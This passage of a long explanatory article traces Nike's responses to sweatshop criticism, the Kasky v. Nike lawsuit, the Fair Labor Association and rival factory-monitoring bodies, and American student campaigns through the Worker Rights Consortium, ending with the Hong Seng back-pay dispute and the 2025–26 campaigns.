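Knight promised nothing about wages, working hours or unions. These were the campaigners' central demands and the ones most likely to raise the price of a shoe, so meeting them was harder than switching to a new glue.

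The speech split the campaign. In 2000 Benjamin publicly praised Nike for removing toxic glues and noted that its Indonesian contractors now paid the minimum wage. Some of her audience were appalled, including a football coach who had resigned rather than wear a Nike logo. Ballinger had meanwhile surveyed 2,300 workers at five Indonesian factories, and a third said they were forced to work overtime. Benjamin and Ballinger could both be right, because she was comparing the factories with their past conditions and he with Nike's promises.

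### "We blew it"

Nike's first corporate responsibility report, in October 2001, was much franker than Knight had been. Nike wrote that "we blew it" on the footballs from Pakistan, three years after Knight claimed that child labour had never been a problem. Nike also asked in the report how well it monitored factories, and answered, "Not well enough."

It cited Indonesia, where university researchers had interviewed workers and found disturbing levels of harassment, far above what Nike's own staff and outside auditors had detected. It also cited Mexico, where Nike's monitors had missed reports of abuse at a factory whose workers later walked out. Nike now had the most confidence in audits of things that appear in written records, such as age and pay, and the least in audits of harassment and union rights.

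The press reported the admission about Pakistan, but according to Common Dreams' *We Blew It* (2001), critics' main demand was still higher wages, which they said would barely affect the price of a shoe.

### Kasky v. Nike

While Nike was becoming more candid, it was also in court over its earlier statements. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, had sued in April 1998 under California's laws against unfair competition and false advertising, which then allowed any private citizen to sue on the public's behalf, even one who had lost nothing. Kasky claimed that Nike had misled the public in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletics directors. Nike had said, for instance, that its contractors followed local laws on pay and on health and safety. Kasky relied on the leaked Ernst & Young audit, which suggested otherwise.

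Nike argued that the First Amendment protected its statements, even if some were wrong. The case therefore depended on whether they counted as public debate or commercial speech. American courts strongly protect debate on public issues and tolerate a good deal of error in it. They give less protection to commercial speech, chiefly advertising, and none if it is misleading. Two lower courts accepted that Nike had been taking part in a public debate about globalisation and dismissed the case.

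In May 2002 the California Supreme Court reinstated the lawsuit by four votes to three. It held that Nike's statements were commercial speech, even though they were also part of a political argument. The court considered the speaker, the audience and the content. Nike sold shoes, it was addressing people who bought them, and it was making factual claims about its own operations that might affect their decision to buy. The court did not decide whether any of the statements were false.

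The dissenting judges thought this unfair, because Nike's critics could exaggerate with full constitutional protection while Nike risked a lawsuit whenever it replied. The majority replied that Nike was in the best position to check facts about its own business. That is convincing for a company that runs its own factories, but less so for Nike, which by its own account kept finding out from other people what its contractors were doing. Still, a company that does not know whether its contractors obey the law can avoid saying that they do.

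The US Supreme Court heard Nike's appeal in April 2003 but dismissed the case in June without deciding it. Nike settled that September, admitting no wrongdoing and promising $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, so no court ruled on whether the company had told the truth.

Nike published no responsibility report for its 2002 or 2003 fiscal years and blamed the lawsuit. The legal risk was real, but it doesn't fully explain the gap. Nike had published its first report while the suit was pending, after its early victories in court, and when it resumed reporting in 2005, the California ruling was still good law. Nike said that it had to weigh the risk against its credibility, that more of its competitors were now reporting, and that its own data had improved. It may also have recognized that a false-advertising suit mainly threatens companies that make themselves look better than they are.

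### The factory list

Nike published its *Corporate Responsibility Report* (2004), named for the fiscal year it covered, on 13 April 2005, and with it put online the names and addresses of more than 700 factories that made its products. In 1999, under pressure from students, it had named 41 factories making university clothing, but it had always refused to publish the full list. Nike's vice-president Hannah Jones explained in a GreenBiz column, *More Collaboration, Please*, that most companies kept such lists secret to protect competitive information, but Nike now thought the benefits to workers outweighed that risk. Brands that used the same factory could share the cost of inspecting it and spend more on fixing the problems they found.

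The report listed persistent problems across the supply chain with wages, working hours, harassment and freedom of association. In that fiscal year, 43% of the new factories Nike inspected failed to win approval, and almost every one needed significant remediation first. Knight wrote that the company's "bumpy original response" to its critics had been his own error. A review committee praised the report's candour but did not verify its data, and complained that Nike gave too few figures from earlier years to show a trend. Its members included a global union leader and someone from the Methodist pension board. Nike's shareholders had rejected the Methodists' request for a review nine years earlier.

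Simon Zadek, who ran the consultancy AccountAbility, had already presented Nike's history as a case of corporate learning in *The Path to Corporate Responsibility* (2004), a Harvard Business Review article. He described five stages in which a company denies responsibility, complies only as far as it must, builds the issue into ordinary management, comes to see a competitive advantage in it, and finally presses the rest of its industry to follow. Jones's column fits the last stage almost perfectly. Zadek was not a disinterested observer, though, since AccountAbility worked with Nike and helped choose the review committee.

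Campaigners thought Nike had mainly learned to manage its image. Connor wrote in 2001 that the company treated sweatshops as a public relations problem, and Bissell called it a world leader in issuing press releases that declared it a world leader. Ballinger told Willamette Week that the "corporate minders" of the Fair Labor Association would never allow open monitoring that would really help workers.

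The factory list does not fit this view well. Public interest in sweatshops had faded by 2004, so Nike was not responding to a scandal, and the list gave its critics the addresses of 700 factories to visit. The Maquila Solidarity Network, a Canadian labour rights group, headed its assessment, *Nike Corporate Responsibility Report 2005* (2005), "Great Leap Forward or More PR Hype?", but still called the disclosure a major breakthrough.

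But the campaigners have a stronger point about what Nike chose to fix. In 1998 Knight left out their demands on wages, hours and union rights, and in 2005 Nike itself listed all three as persistent problems. Nike had certainly learned to describe its factories more honestly, but it is harder to say whether it had made them much better, apart from the air. Nike wrote that it remained "profoundly challenged" to measure the effect of its own efforts, and that audit results were not a useful measure of progress.

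## The Fair Labor Association and rival monitoring bodies

By 2001 Nike was relying on the Fair Labor Association (FLA) for much of its outside monitoring. The FLA is a multistakeholder monitoring body, meaning one that companies govern jointly with groups such as universities, unions or non-governmental organisations (NGOs). It grew out of the Clinton administration's Apparel Industry Partnership of August 1996.

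### Why the unions left

The partnership included ten clothing and footwear companies, two unions and five human rights, consumer and religious groups, according to the International Labor Rights Fund (1998), which took part. The companies were competitors, so they needed antitrust clearance even to discuss common labour standards. The Journal of Commerce's *Labor Standards To Get Broad Input* (1996) reported that the Justice Department gave it that autumn.

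*Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights* (Anner 2012) describes the bargaining, in which the unions and several NGOs wanted a living wage (enough to cover the basic needs of workers and their dependants), public factory locations, a strict cap on hours, and monitors free of company influence. The companies said they did not necessarily object, but that Wal-Mart and other big buyers would never join on those terms. This argument conveniently let them turn the proposals down without opposing them.

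Freedom of association was even harder to agree on. The companies first resisted including it because nobody could enforce it in China, where the law does not allow independent unions. They later agreed to include it in the text. The unions and NGOs then proposed warning governments that they could lose the companies' orders for suppressing unions. The companies threatened to leave, and the proposal was dropped.

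On 14 April 1997 the partnership announced a code of conduct and principles for monitoring it. The code banned forced labour, set a minimum age of 15 (or 14 where local law allowed), and limited the working week to 48 hours plus 12 hours of overtime, except in "extraordinary business circumstances." It called wages essential to meeting workers' basic needs, but required only the legal minimum or the prevailing industry wage, whichever was higher.

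Settling how to enforce the code took another year and a half. Official talks stalled in spring 1998, and half the members carried on informally. Worldwide Faith News (1998) reported that this group left out UNITE, the main clothing workers' union, and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of religious investors. The agreement they reached on 2 November provided for the FLA. In his *Statement on the Agreement on Fighting Sweatshop Practices* (Clinton, 1998), the president said it would give Americans confidence that their clothes "are made under decent and humane working conditions."

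UNITE walked out the next day. A union of department store workers and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, followed a day later, as Greenhouse (1998) reported in *Two more unions reject agreement*. In a statement quoted in Multinational Monitor, UNITE listed several "fatal flaws." It said the agreement took no meaningful step towards a living wage and did little for workers in countries that suppressed unions. It also objected that companies would choose and pay their own monitors, who could leave up to 95% of a company's factories uninspected. The Interfaith Center also refused to sign, objecting that a legal minimum wage might not cover basic needs and that the monitoring was not credibly independent.

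The International Labor Rights Fund endorsed the agreement a month later. It eventually changed its mind about the approach, and its *Future of Fashion* (2019) discusses multistakeholder initiatives in a chapter headed "Fatally Flawed."

### The rules of 1998

The Apparel Industry Partnership's *Fair Labor Association, Charter Document, Preliminary Agreement* (1998) sets out the founding rules. The board had six company directors, six from labour groups and NGOs, and a chair acceptable to both sides. Amending the code or expelling a company required two thirds of each side, so any three directors from one side could block either. This made the code hard to weaken or strengthen, and it let three company directors prevent another company's expulsion. Certifying a company required only a simple majority of the 13 board members.

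Companies paid annual dues of $5,000 to $100,000, depending on revenue. Each company also chose and paid a monitor accredited by the FLA, which refunded up to half the cost in the early years. The monitor's fee could not depend on its findings, and there were limits on the monitor's other business with the company. This resembled the arrangement with Ernst & Young that Phil Knight had defended, except that the FLA could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

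The company also proposed which factories to inspect. The FLA's executive director could change the list if it included too few of the riskier ones, but otherwise had to presume the company's choices were sound.

A brand that used 100 factories could exempt up to 15 as minor, for instance because it bought no more than a tenth of their output. Monitors had to inspect 30% of the other 85, or about 26, during an initial period of two or three years. After that the normal rate was 10% a year, or eight to nine factories, though the FLA could lower it to 5%, or about four. UNITE's figure of 95% was correct for a single year at the lowest rate, but rather harsh as a description of the whole scheme.

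The public would get an annual report on each company, naming the countries where it produced but not the factories. The FLA had to keep the factory list secret, and even its own staff saw the names only in code.

Under the charter, a company could comply even if some of its factories did not meet the code. It had to run the required monitoring, correct violations promptly and take steps to stop serious ones recurring elsewhere. This was probably the only workable definition for a brand with hundreds of suppliers, but it guaranteed much less than Clinton had promised. The FLA's mark on a shirt would show that the brand had a system for inspecting factories, but not whether the factory that made the shirt met the code.

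### The FLA takes over the auditing

The FLA published its first monitoring reports in 2003, more than six years after the partnership began. By then it had changed the rules that UNITE disliked most. In the audits Anner studied, which date from 2002 onwards, the FLA itself hired and paid the auditors, who visited a random sample of its members' suppliers. It posted each audit online, with the country and the brand but without the factory's name or address.

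The auditors became more independent, but they visited fewer factories. The FLA inspected about 120 a year, roughly 3% of the total and below the minimum rate in the original charter. Companies still had to monitor their suppliers themselves.

Universities had joined under the Apparel Industry Partnership's amended *Fair Labor Association Charter Document* (1999). By 2011 the association's board had six members each from companies, universities and NGOs. About 65 companies and more than 200 universities were members, but no unions were. Several unions had instead backed a rival body, the Worker Rights Consortium, which investigates workers' complaints.

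The FLA had an income of $4.35 million in 2010, including $3.7 million from membership dues. Companies paid about two thirds of the dues and, with their fees for monitoring and workshops, supplied roughly 65% of the budget. Anner argues that companies did not need to give the staff orders, because everyone knew the companies could leave and join an easier scheme.

Auret van Heerden, then the FLA's president, regarded the companies' role as the association's main strength. He called it "a stroke of absolute genius" to use the contract between brand and supplier to deliver public goods, since a big brand's contract was more persuasive than local labour law. That is true when the brand wants to use the contract this way, and Anner asked which violations brands were willing to use it to address.

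### The alternatives

Companies had several schemes to choose from. A non-profit now called Social Accountability International published SA8000, a standard for individual factories, in 1997. The Ethical Trading Initiative began in Britain in 1998. The Dutch Clean Clothes Campaign, unions and retail associations set up the Fair Wear Foundation in 1999. WRAP followed in 2000, with $1.3 million from the trade association for American clothing and footwear companies.

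| Body | Who runs it | Wage standard | How it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLA | Companies, universities and NGOs | Legal minimum or prevailing wage in the 1997 code | Audits a sample of members' suppliers |
| SA8000 | A non-profit, advised by companies, unions and NGOs | Basic needs and some discretionary income | Accredited firms certify single factories |
| Ethical Trading Initiative | Companies, unions and NGOs | Basic needs and some discretionary income | Members report on their own progress |
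| WRAP | A non-profit founded with industry money | Legal minimum | Accredited firms certify single factories |
| Fair Wear Foundation | Industry associations and labour groups, half each | Basic needs of the family and some discretionary income | Its own teams audit members' suppliers |

Three of these codes included the living wage that the American companies had refused. But Fair Wear's auditors recorded wage problems at 81% of the factories they visited, so a stricter code did not necessarily mean better pay. Certification did not guarantee safety either. The AFL-CIO's *Responsibility Outsourced* (2013) includes among its failures Ali Enterprises, an SA8000-certified factory in Karachi that burned in 2012.

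### What FLA auditors found, and what they missed

Anner coded all 805 audits the FLA carried out between 2002 and 2010, which listed 14,401 violations. Health and safety made up 40% of them, and wages, benefits and hours another 31%. Freedom of association accounted for only 5%, or less than one violation per factory.

There are good reasons to think this was too low. The auditors found no breach of union rights in Guatemala in the whole period, although independent experts rated the country among the worst for those rights. In 2004 they found no blacklisting of union members anywhere in the world, while the US State Department reported strong evidence of it in Central American export zones. Anner also compared the FLA's results by country with two independent ratings of labour rights. The ratings agreed fairly well with each other (a correlation of 0.63) but poorly with the FLA's results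 (0.16 and 0.31). Some mismatch is to be expected, since the ratings cover whole countries and the FLA visited only its members' suppliers, but this does not easily explain why auditors found no union rights violations in Guatemala in eight years.

The FLA also accepted complaints from outsiders, and 32% of the violations documented in these cases concerned freedom of association. The people who complain are often union supporters, so that figure may be too high for factories in general. There were only 19 cases, and more than half came from Central America and the Caribbean, where unions had allies abroad. None came from Vietnam, the FLA's second-largest source of goods.

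Even when auditors found breaches of union rights, factories often failed to correct them. According to the FLA's own figures for 2007–2010, factories at least partly corrected 38.5% of these breaches, compared with an average of 72% for other kinds. The FLA said that union cases were complicated and took longer. But the usual remedy was to write a policy or hold a training session, and Anner found no case in which a factory was penalised. Training is unlikely to change a manager who fired organisers on purpose, though it may help one who doesn't know the law.

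Russell Athletic announced in October 2008 that it would close a unionised factory in Honduras. The FLA's auditors reported no evidence "beyond a shadow of doubt" of hostility to the union, a stricter standard than criminal courts use. After protests, the FLA brought in Adrian Goldin, a consultant to the International Labour Organization. He concluded that the union was a significant reason for the closure. He also criticised the auditors for interviewing workers in groups inside the factory, for a time with a manager outside the door. The FLA still accepted that the closure was mainly a business decision, and changed its position only after about 110 universities had ended or not renewed their contracts with Russell.

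### Apple and Foxconn

The FLA's biggest case was outside the clothing trade. Foxconn, which assembles Apple's phones and tablets in China, had become notorious after 13 workers killed themselves in 2010 and an explosion killed three more in 2011. Apple joined the FLA in early 2012, paying $250,000 in dues and another six-figure sum for an investigation.

The FLA's report in March was 197 pages long, while most of its audits ran to fewer than 16. It was quite damning on the subjects that auditors usually handle well. About 43% of the workers interviewed had experienced or witnessed an accident. Foxconn paid unscheduled overtime in half-hour blocks, so a worker who stayed 29 minutes was not paid for that time. The FLA blamed excessive overtime partly on high staff turnover and did not mention Apple's short deadlines.

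The Fair Labor Association (FLA) gave Foxconn until July 2013 to bring working hours within Chinese law. Anner objects that a private American organisation had in effect tolerated another 15 months of illegal hours. The complaint is fair, though the FLA had no power to enforce Chinese law, and the authorities with that power had evidently not enforced it.

The report was weaker on unions. Managers dominated the official union, and most workers did not know that it represented them. The FLA recommended elections without management interference and told Foxconn to delete a ban on strikes from its employee handbook, though deleting the ban did not make strikes legal in China.

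Vietnam had a similar problem, because the only legal unions belonged to the official federation. Better Work, a factory inspection programme run by the ILO and the World Bank, therefore rated every Vietnamese factory it inspected as violating freedom of association. FLA auditors there typically found a breach of one of their 24 benchmarks for freedom of association. At an Adidas supplier in 2007 they found two breaches: an unregistered collective agreement and suggestion boxes that management had removed for "maintenance."

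### A test of the explanation

Anner believes company influence explains the pattern. Brands gain respectability when auditors find blocked fire exits, but a strong union at a supplier could raise costs and reduce management's control. If he is right, a monitoring body in which labour has more power should find more violations of union rights.

Fair Wear is a monitoring body whose audits are unusually thorough. Three local specialists spend an average of nine and a half person-days on each factory and interview workers away from the factory before the visit. In *Do Codes of Conduct Improve Worker Rights in Supply Chains?*, Egels-Zandén and Lindholm examined all 288 Fair Wear audits from 2004 to 2012, which covered 229 factories. The auditors found discrimination against union members or interference with unions at just 4% of the factories, and harassment at 2%, although local experts had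 told the auditors that both were serious risks.

This suggests that auditing is poorly suited to finding such violations, whoever sits on the board. Anner's explanation still seems right for Russell, where the FLA had an expert's finding and set it aside. Auditors can miss violations that are hard to see, and a body that depends on companies can also be reluctant to act on known violations.

A later study, *Between legitimacy and cost* (2024), reports fewer violations of the right to form a union than of the rights to run one and to bargain collectively. Suppliers apparently tolerate a union more readily when it costs them little. Effective bargaining was also the union right most strongly associated with compliance on other standards, so a monitor that overlooks it may miss what would help most.

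Egels-Zandén and Lindholm also asked whether factories improved. Fair Wear had audited 43 of them at least twice, on average 26 months apart, and the mean number of problems fell from 22.1 to 18.8. The fall was statistically significant, but the study had no comparison group, so some of these factories might have improved without the audits. Factories also often got worse in one area while improving in another. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm think this creates an "illusion of improvement," since an auditor who returns to check on earlier problems will notice the fixed ones more than the new ones.

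The results for particular rights were weaker. The study tested eight areas in three ways each and found two significant improvements, one in child labour and one in employment contracts. With 24 tests, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The child labour result is still encouraging, because every factory where auditors had found children working had corrected the problem by the second audit.

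### The 2020 review and the FLA's reply

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 multistakeholder initiatives in clothing, farming, mining and other industries, including the FLA and the four rivals in the table. It drew on a decade of interviews and document analysis that began at Harvard Law School. It concluded that "this grand experiment has failed" as a way of protecting human rights, though the bodies could still be useful for learning and building trust.

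Almost a third of the 40 bodies had no complaints procedure. Only 13% of the bodies that disclosed their governance had members of the affected groups, such as workers, on their main decision-making body. Of eight prominent supply-chain schemes, only one required a living wage by a fixed date. Only five of the 20 oldest bodies had, in the previous five years, directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect.

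These figures show that most of the bodies were poorly designed for detecting abuses or compensating victims. They do not measure how workers would have fared without the bodies, and MSI Integrity found that outside research on that question was sparse and mixed. "Unproven" would have been a safer verdict than "failed," though the lack of proof after nearly thirty years still counts against the bodies.

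The FLA replied in its *Statement on the Not Fit-For-Purpose report* that the review started from a "faulty premise," because the FLA had never set out to replace government regulation. The Ethical Trading Initiative's *Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives, report response* (2020) welcomed the review but cautioned that the label "multi-stakeholder initiative" covered a wide range of organisations. The FLA's point is reasonable, and MSI Integrity also wanted governments to regulate. But van Heerden had promoted the FLA partly by arguing that a brand's contract was more persuasive than the local law.

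### The FLA since 2011

In 2011 the FLA moved closer to its early critics on pay by revising its code to recognise a right to earnings that cover basic needs and leave some discretionary income. Employers must still pay at least the legal or prevailing wage. Where that falls short, they are to work with the FLA towards the higher level, but the code sets no deadline. The FLA has since concentrated on helping members collect wage data from factories and compare it with estimates of a living wage.

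The Fair Labor Association (FLA) now accredits companies after a review lasting several years. According to *FLA welcomes new company members at July 2025 board meeting* (2025), the review evaluates a company's systems for protecting workers, so the FLA still certifies those systems rather than individual products. The brands ALO and Barbour joined at the July 2025 meeting and began working towards accreditation. Chris Lu, a former US deputy labor secretary, became chair that autumn (Fair Labor Association, 2025).

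A new director, Fulya Pınar Özcan, who represents the Turkish textile workers' union Öz İplik-İş, was also introduced at the July meeting, almost 27 years after the American unions walked out.

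## Student campaigns and university clothing licences

American universities own their names and logos, and they sell clothing companies, known as licensees, the right to print them on sweatshirts and caps. The contract can require a licensee to meet labour standards, and the university can end the contract if it doesn't. In the late 1990s students began to use these contracts to put pressure on the brands.

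Persuading a university was much easier than persuading shoppers. Campaigners had to change the minds of thousands of customers to hurt Nike's sales in shops, but on a campus they had to persuade only one administration, and they could occupy its offices if it refused. A brand that loses a university's licence loses all its sales of that university's shirts, including those to football fans who have never heard of the dispute. IndustriALL (2015), a global union federation, quoted a student organiser who wanted universities to drop brands that violated workers' rights anywhere in their supply chains. A campaign over university clothing could therefore affect a factory that mostly made other things.

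### From Duke to the sit-ins

In summer 1997 the clothing workers' union UNITE hired eleven interns to work on sweatshops. One of them, Tico Almeida, returned to Duke University and started a campaign there. The following spring Duke adopted a code for its licensees. According to Elliott and Freeman, the code called for independent monitoring and required licensees to disclose the name and address of every plant that produced Duke clothing.

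That spring, fifty students from similar campaigns met in New York and founded United Students Against Sweatshops (USAS). By 2000 it had chapters on nearly 140 campuses. USAS first demanded a stronger code from the Collegiate Licensing Company, the agent for about 160 universities.

Codes spread quickly, but most early ones were weak. In the Carnegie Council's *Speaking with a Unified Voice* (2000), a Brown University student said they often left out women's rights, the right to organise, public disclosure of factory addresses and a living wage. Administrators told students that a living wage could not be calculated. Many universities also joined the Fair Labor Association (FLA) without consulting students. In early 1999 students held sit-ins at Duke, Georgetown, Wisconsin, North Carolina and Arizona. The Arizona sit-in lasted 226 hours.

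The students' clearest early success was getting factory locations disclosed. Brands had called them a trade secret, but on 7 October 1999 Nike published the locations of 41 factories that made clothing for Duke, North Carolina, Georgetown, Michigan and Arizona. After that it was harder to argue that disclosure would ruin a company, though Nike withheld its full list until 2005.

USAS had given universities until 15 October to get the FLA to improve its rules. The FLA rejected USAS's proposals, and on 19 October USAS announced a rival body, the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC). Administrations were reluctant to join. Students at Purdue went on hunger strike for ten days, and police arrested 54 protesters at Wisconsin. The WRC had 58 member universities by October 2000 and more than eighty by the following June, though some also stayed in the FLA.

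### Nike's reprisals

Brown was the first university to announce that it would join the WRC. In spring 2000 Nike ended its contract to supply Brown with hockey equipment. It also broke off talks about a new contract with the University of Michigan. When the University of Oregon joined, Phil Knight, who had studied there, cancelled a planned gift of $30 million. AlterNet reported that Oregon's president then repeatedly praised Nike in interviews as a leader on fair labour.

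These reprisals exposed a weakness in the students' strategy. Licensees pay universities, and sports brands also sponsor their teams, so a university that threatens a brand puts its own income at risk. A $30 million gift was worth far more to Oregon than anything it could earn from a stricter code.

### How the WRC works

Unlike the FLA, the WRC takes no money from companies, and it takes none from unions either. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts its budget at about $2 million, with about 65% of its revenue coming from universities and most of the rest from federal and foundation grants. Each university with a licensing programme pays 1% of its licensing revenue, with a minimum of $1,500 and a maximum of $50,000. The board has six university administrators, six students and six labour and human rights experts.

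Universities that join the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) must adopt a code of conduct, work towards including it in their contracts with licensees, and ask licensees for a list of factories every quarter. The WRC's model code requires a living wage, but universities can join without adopting that part. Local organisations teach workers what the codes say and how to complain confidentially.

An investigation usually begins with a complaint. *Our Work*, by the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC), explains that investigators interview workers away from the factory and without management's knowledge. The WRC usually gives the licensee a chance to correct violations before it publishes a report that names the factory and includes the companies' responses. The WRC tells brands to stay with the factory and fix the problems.

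Northstar Manufacturing, a Thai factory that made clothes for Peter Millar and Mizuno, shows why the location of interviews matters. WRC staff told their board in April 2025 that the factory had paid workers half the minimum wage, taken their passports, locked them in hidden dormitories and told them to lie to auditors about their pay. An auditor who interviewed these workers inside the factory would probably have learned little.

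However, this method finds only factories where somebody knows how to complain and dares to, so it can't be used to measure how common abuses are. Managers who were not expecting an investigation may also refuse to show their payroll records, which later became an issue in the Hong Seng case.

### Mexico, Honduras and Indonesia

The WRC's first case was Kukdong, a Korean-owned factory in Mexico that sewed university sweatshirts for Nike and Reebok. In January 2001 more than 800 workers stopped work after the factory fired several of their leaders. The WRC investigated within weeks. Elliott and Freeman report that the WRC found more work was needed but praised the factory and the brands for "significant constructive steps." The brands kept buying from the factory, and that September it signed a contract with an independent union, which was very rare in Mexican export factories.

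Russell Athletic's closure of a unionised Honduran plant was a harder case, because the jobs were already gone. But so many universities dropped Russell that it gave in. The Nation's *Pressured by Students, Nike Agrees to Help Workers in Honduras* reports that Russell rehired the 1,200 workers in November 2009. A later agreement guaranteed the right to organise to all workers employed in Honduras by Russell's parent company, Fruit of the Loom. In Guatemala, Phillips-Van Heusen had permanently closed its unionised plant after a campaign that could not threaten its contracts in the same way.

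The next two disputes were about severance pay. Two of Nike's Honduran subcontractors closed in January 2009, owing about 1,800 workers more than $2 million. Nike maintained that this was the subcontractors' debt. Wisconsin ended its licensing contract with Nike, and Cornell threatened to do the same. In July 2010 Nike agreed to put $1.54 million, or about $860 per worker, into a relief fund.

PT Kizone, an Indonesian factory with about 2,800 workers, closed in 2011 after its owner fled. Other buyers contributed to the workers' severance pay, but adidas refused, leaving about $1.8 million unpaid. More than a dozen universities ended their contracts with adidas, and Wisconsin asked a court to decide whether the company had breached its licence. adidas settled in April 2013 for an undisclosed sum.

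Neither Nike nor adidas had employed these workers, and a labour inspector could not easily have made either company pay. The university codes made each brand responsible for the factories it used, and universities could enforce the codes because brands had to accept them to sell university-licensed clothing.

### Two attempts to go further

In these cases students reacted after something had gone wrong. In 2005 USAS proposed the Designated Suppliers Program to deal with the causes. Licensees would have had to buy a growing share of their university clothing from approved factories that paid a living wage and had a union or other body representing the workers. Licensees would also have had to pay prices high enough to cover those wages and order enough to keep the factories in business.

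Dozens of universities endorsed the scheme, but antitrust law was an obstacle because competing brands would be accepting common terms for what they bought. In December 2011 the Justice Department finally said that it did not intend to challenge the scheme, but universities never put it into operation.

Knights Apparel, a big supplier of university clothing, tested a similar idea at its Alta Gracia factory. It opened the factory in 2010 in a Dominican town where a unionised cap factory had closed three years earlier. Alta Gracia paid about three times the minimum wage, recognised a union and let the WRC check its compliance. Hundreds of campus shops sold its shirts, but it began with only about 120 workers, and the large brands did not copy it. It showed that a factory could pay a living wage and still find customers on campuses, though it had the help of a committed owner and a lot of free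 publicity.

### Nike closes its factories to the WRC

In 2015 Nike stopped giving the WRC access to its suppliers' factories and admitted only inspectors it had approved, such as its own auditors and those of Better Work. A Georgetown student objected that the WRC had detected violations the other auditors had missed (Type Investigations, 2016).

In December 2016, students occupied offices at Georgetown for about 35 hours. The university agreed to renew Nike's contract only if the company signed the university's code of conduct. The students recalled in The Nation's *These Georgetown Students Fought Nike—and Won* that they then had to make sure Nike accepted these terms. In July 2017, they joined a day of protest initiated by more than ten garment unions in Asia and Central America. The next month, Nike and Georgetown reached an agreement that restored the Worker Rights Consortium's access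 to Nike's supplier factories.

### Hong Seng

The longest dispute concerned Hong Seng Knitting, a Nike supplier in Bangkok. Orders fell during the pandemic in 2020, and Thai law required factories that suspended workers to pay them part of their wages. According to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Factory* (2023), Hong Seng pressed its workers to sign forms saying they wanted unpaid leave. The WRC calculated that this cost them nearly $600,000 between May and October, an average of $172 each, or more than 15 days' pay. By 2023, with the interest Thai law requires, the factory owed over $800,000 to more than 3,300 people.

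Kyaw San Oo, a Burmese migrant, criticised the scheme on Facebook. The factory reported him to the police, and he fled Thailand with his wife and baby son.

Nike said that most of the workers had volunteered. It cited an audit it had commissioned from Elevate, but would not show the audit to the WRC. According to *Students protest Crimson Apparel labor practices* (2022), in The Crimson White at the University of Alabama, Nike had remedied only about 1% of the claims by March 2022.

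The Fair Labor Association (FLA) received a complaint in March 2024 and spent seven months investigating. Its investigator, an expert in Thai labour law, had the factory's records and interviewed or surveyed hundreds of workers. In its fact sheet *Fair Labor Investigation* (2025), first issued that April, the FLA called the WRC's original inquiry incomplete because the pandemic had limited the WRC's contact with workers and the WRC had not seen those records. The investigator concluded that the unpaid leave was legal in Thailand but breached the FLA's standards, and she found no widespread coercion. She recommended compensation for part of the lost income.

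The WRC cited a ruling by the Thai government that the forms were not a lawful reason to withhold pay. The FLA also had government documents, and the two bodies never agreed on the law. The FLA had better records, but its investigator asked workers in 2024 about forms they had signed in 2020, and she accepted that they might not have understood the consequences. It is also hard to see why thousands of low-paid workers would willingly give up money they were legally owed, so the WRC's account is more plausible on that point.

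Nike eventually paid more than the FLA's investigator had recommended. Scott Nova, the WRC's director, told universities in an April 2025 memo that Nike would pay twice the back pay the FLA had proposed (Nova 2025, *WRC Update*). He objected that workers would get no interest and that some would get paid leave instead of cash. He also objected to the $1,746 for Kyaw San Oo, which was about what any worker in Thailand would receive at the end of an ordinary contract.

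According to the Fair Labor Association, by December 2025 all the workers had received or were receiving full wages for the unpaid days. Kyaw San Oo had also agreed to a further payment. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Wronged migrant worker at Nike supplier factory finally compensated* put the award to him and his wife at $42,000, about 24 times the original offer. It gave much of the credit to Nazma Akter, a Bangladeshi union leader who had resigned from the FLA's board over the case, and also credited the students, who had pressed Nike for years.

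Russell had given in about a year after announcing the closure, while Hong Seng's workers waited five years for money that Nike could easily have afforded. Universities kept writing to Nike about the case, but they were much slower to end contracts than they had been with Russell. Nike was also a much more valuable partner.

### Small market, short memories, closed factories

The campus market is small. In the Worker Rights Consortium's *$12 million in back pay at 19 collegiate factories* (2024), Nova wrote that hundreds of thousands of workers in dozens of countries sew university goods. By comparison, Bangladesh alone has about two million garment workers in the factories covered by its safety agreement. The consortium had recovered the $12 million since 2022 for more than 20,000 people, or roughly $600 each. This is a lot of money for an organisation of its size, but it reached at most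 about a tenth of the people who make university clothing. Remedies also benefit some workers outside the campus market, because they usually cover everyone at a factory, including those who sew for other customers.

Student campaigns also lose members as students graduate. Teaching Social Action records that San José State University joined the WRC after a student campaign in 2007, left during budget cuts in the early 2010s, and rejoined in December 2017 after a campaign by new students. Membership cost $3,000. In Elliott and Freeman's 1999 survey of 94 USAS activists, nearly half said they would give their time to another cause if they were not working on sweatshops. USAS later turned towards workers in the United States.

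Many of the WRC's successes come after a factory has closed. Style Avenue in El Salvador shut owing its workers $1.8 million. Nova, Mathur and Hensler (2025) report in *Final Back Pay Distribution at Style Avenue* that Outerstuff, which had made university clothing there for years, provided the money, and workers received an average of 18 months' wages. In Haiti, Digneron Manufacturing owed 1,600 workers $762,000 when it closed, according to Mathur and Hensler (2025) in *$762,000 in Back Pay for Workers Making Collegiate Apparel in Haiti*. Such payments can support a family for months, but the workers still have to find new jobs, and Russell was exceptional in rehiring a whole workforce.

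The WRC does win changes in factories that stay open. *Sweeping Labor Rights Progress at Collegiate Supplier to Lululemon in the Philippines* (Hensler, Nova and Abimourched, 2025) describes how the WRC got violations of union rights corrected at a plant with nearly 2,000 workers. At another factory, Grupo Merlet, managers ignored a court order to reinstate a union leader and offered him his job back only after the WRC intervened. FLA auditors had rarely secured such results on union rights. However, both accounts come from the WRC, and nobody has compared its results with those at similar factories it did not visit.

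### The campaigns in 2025–26

The WRC now seems stronger than the student movement that founded it. It has close to 150 member universities, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Worker Rights Consortium* page. In the minutes of its April 2025 board meeting, the Worker Rights Consortium (2025) recorded resolved cases at more than 30 factories, involving 28 licensees. Board members were worried about federal cuts to partner organisations' international funding.

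The board also discussed who should fill the student seats. A new group, Students for International Labor Solidarity (SILS), had grown out of the Hong Seng campaign as USAS shifted to domestic work. Inequality.org's *Students for International Labor Solidarity* lists Michigan, Texas, Berkeley and New York University among the campuses involved in its launch. The board could not agree on changing its rules and left them unchanged.

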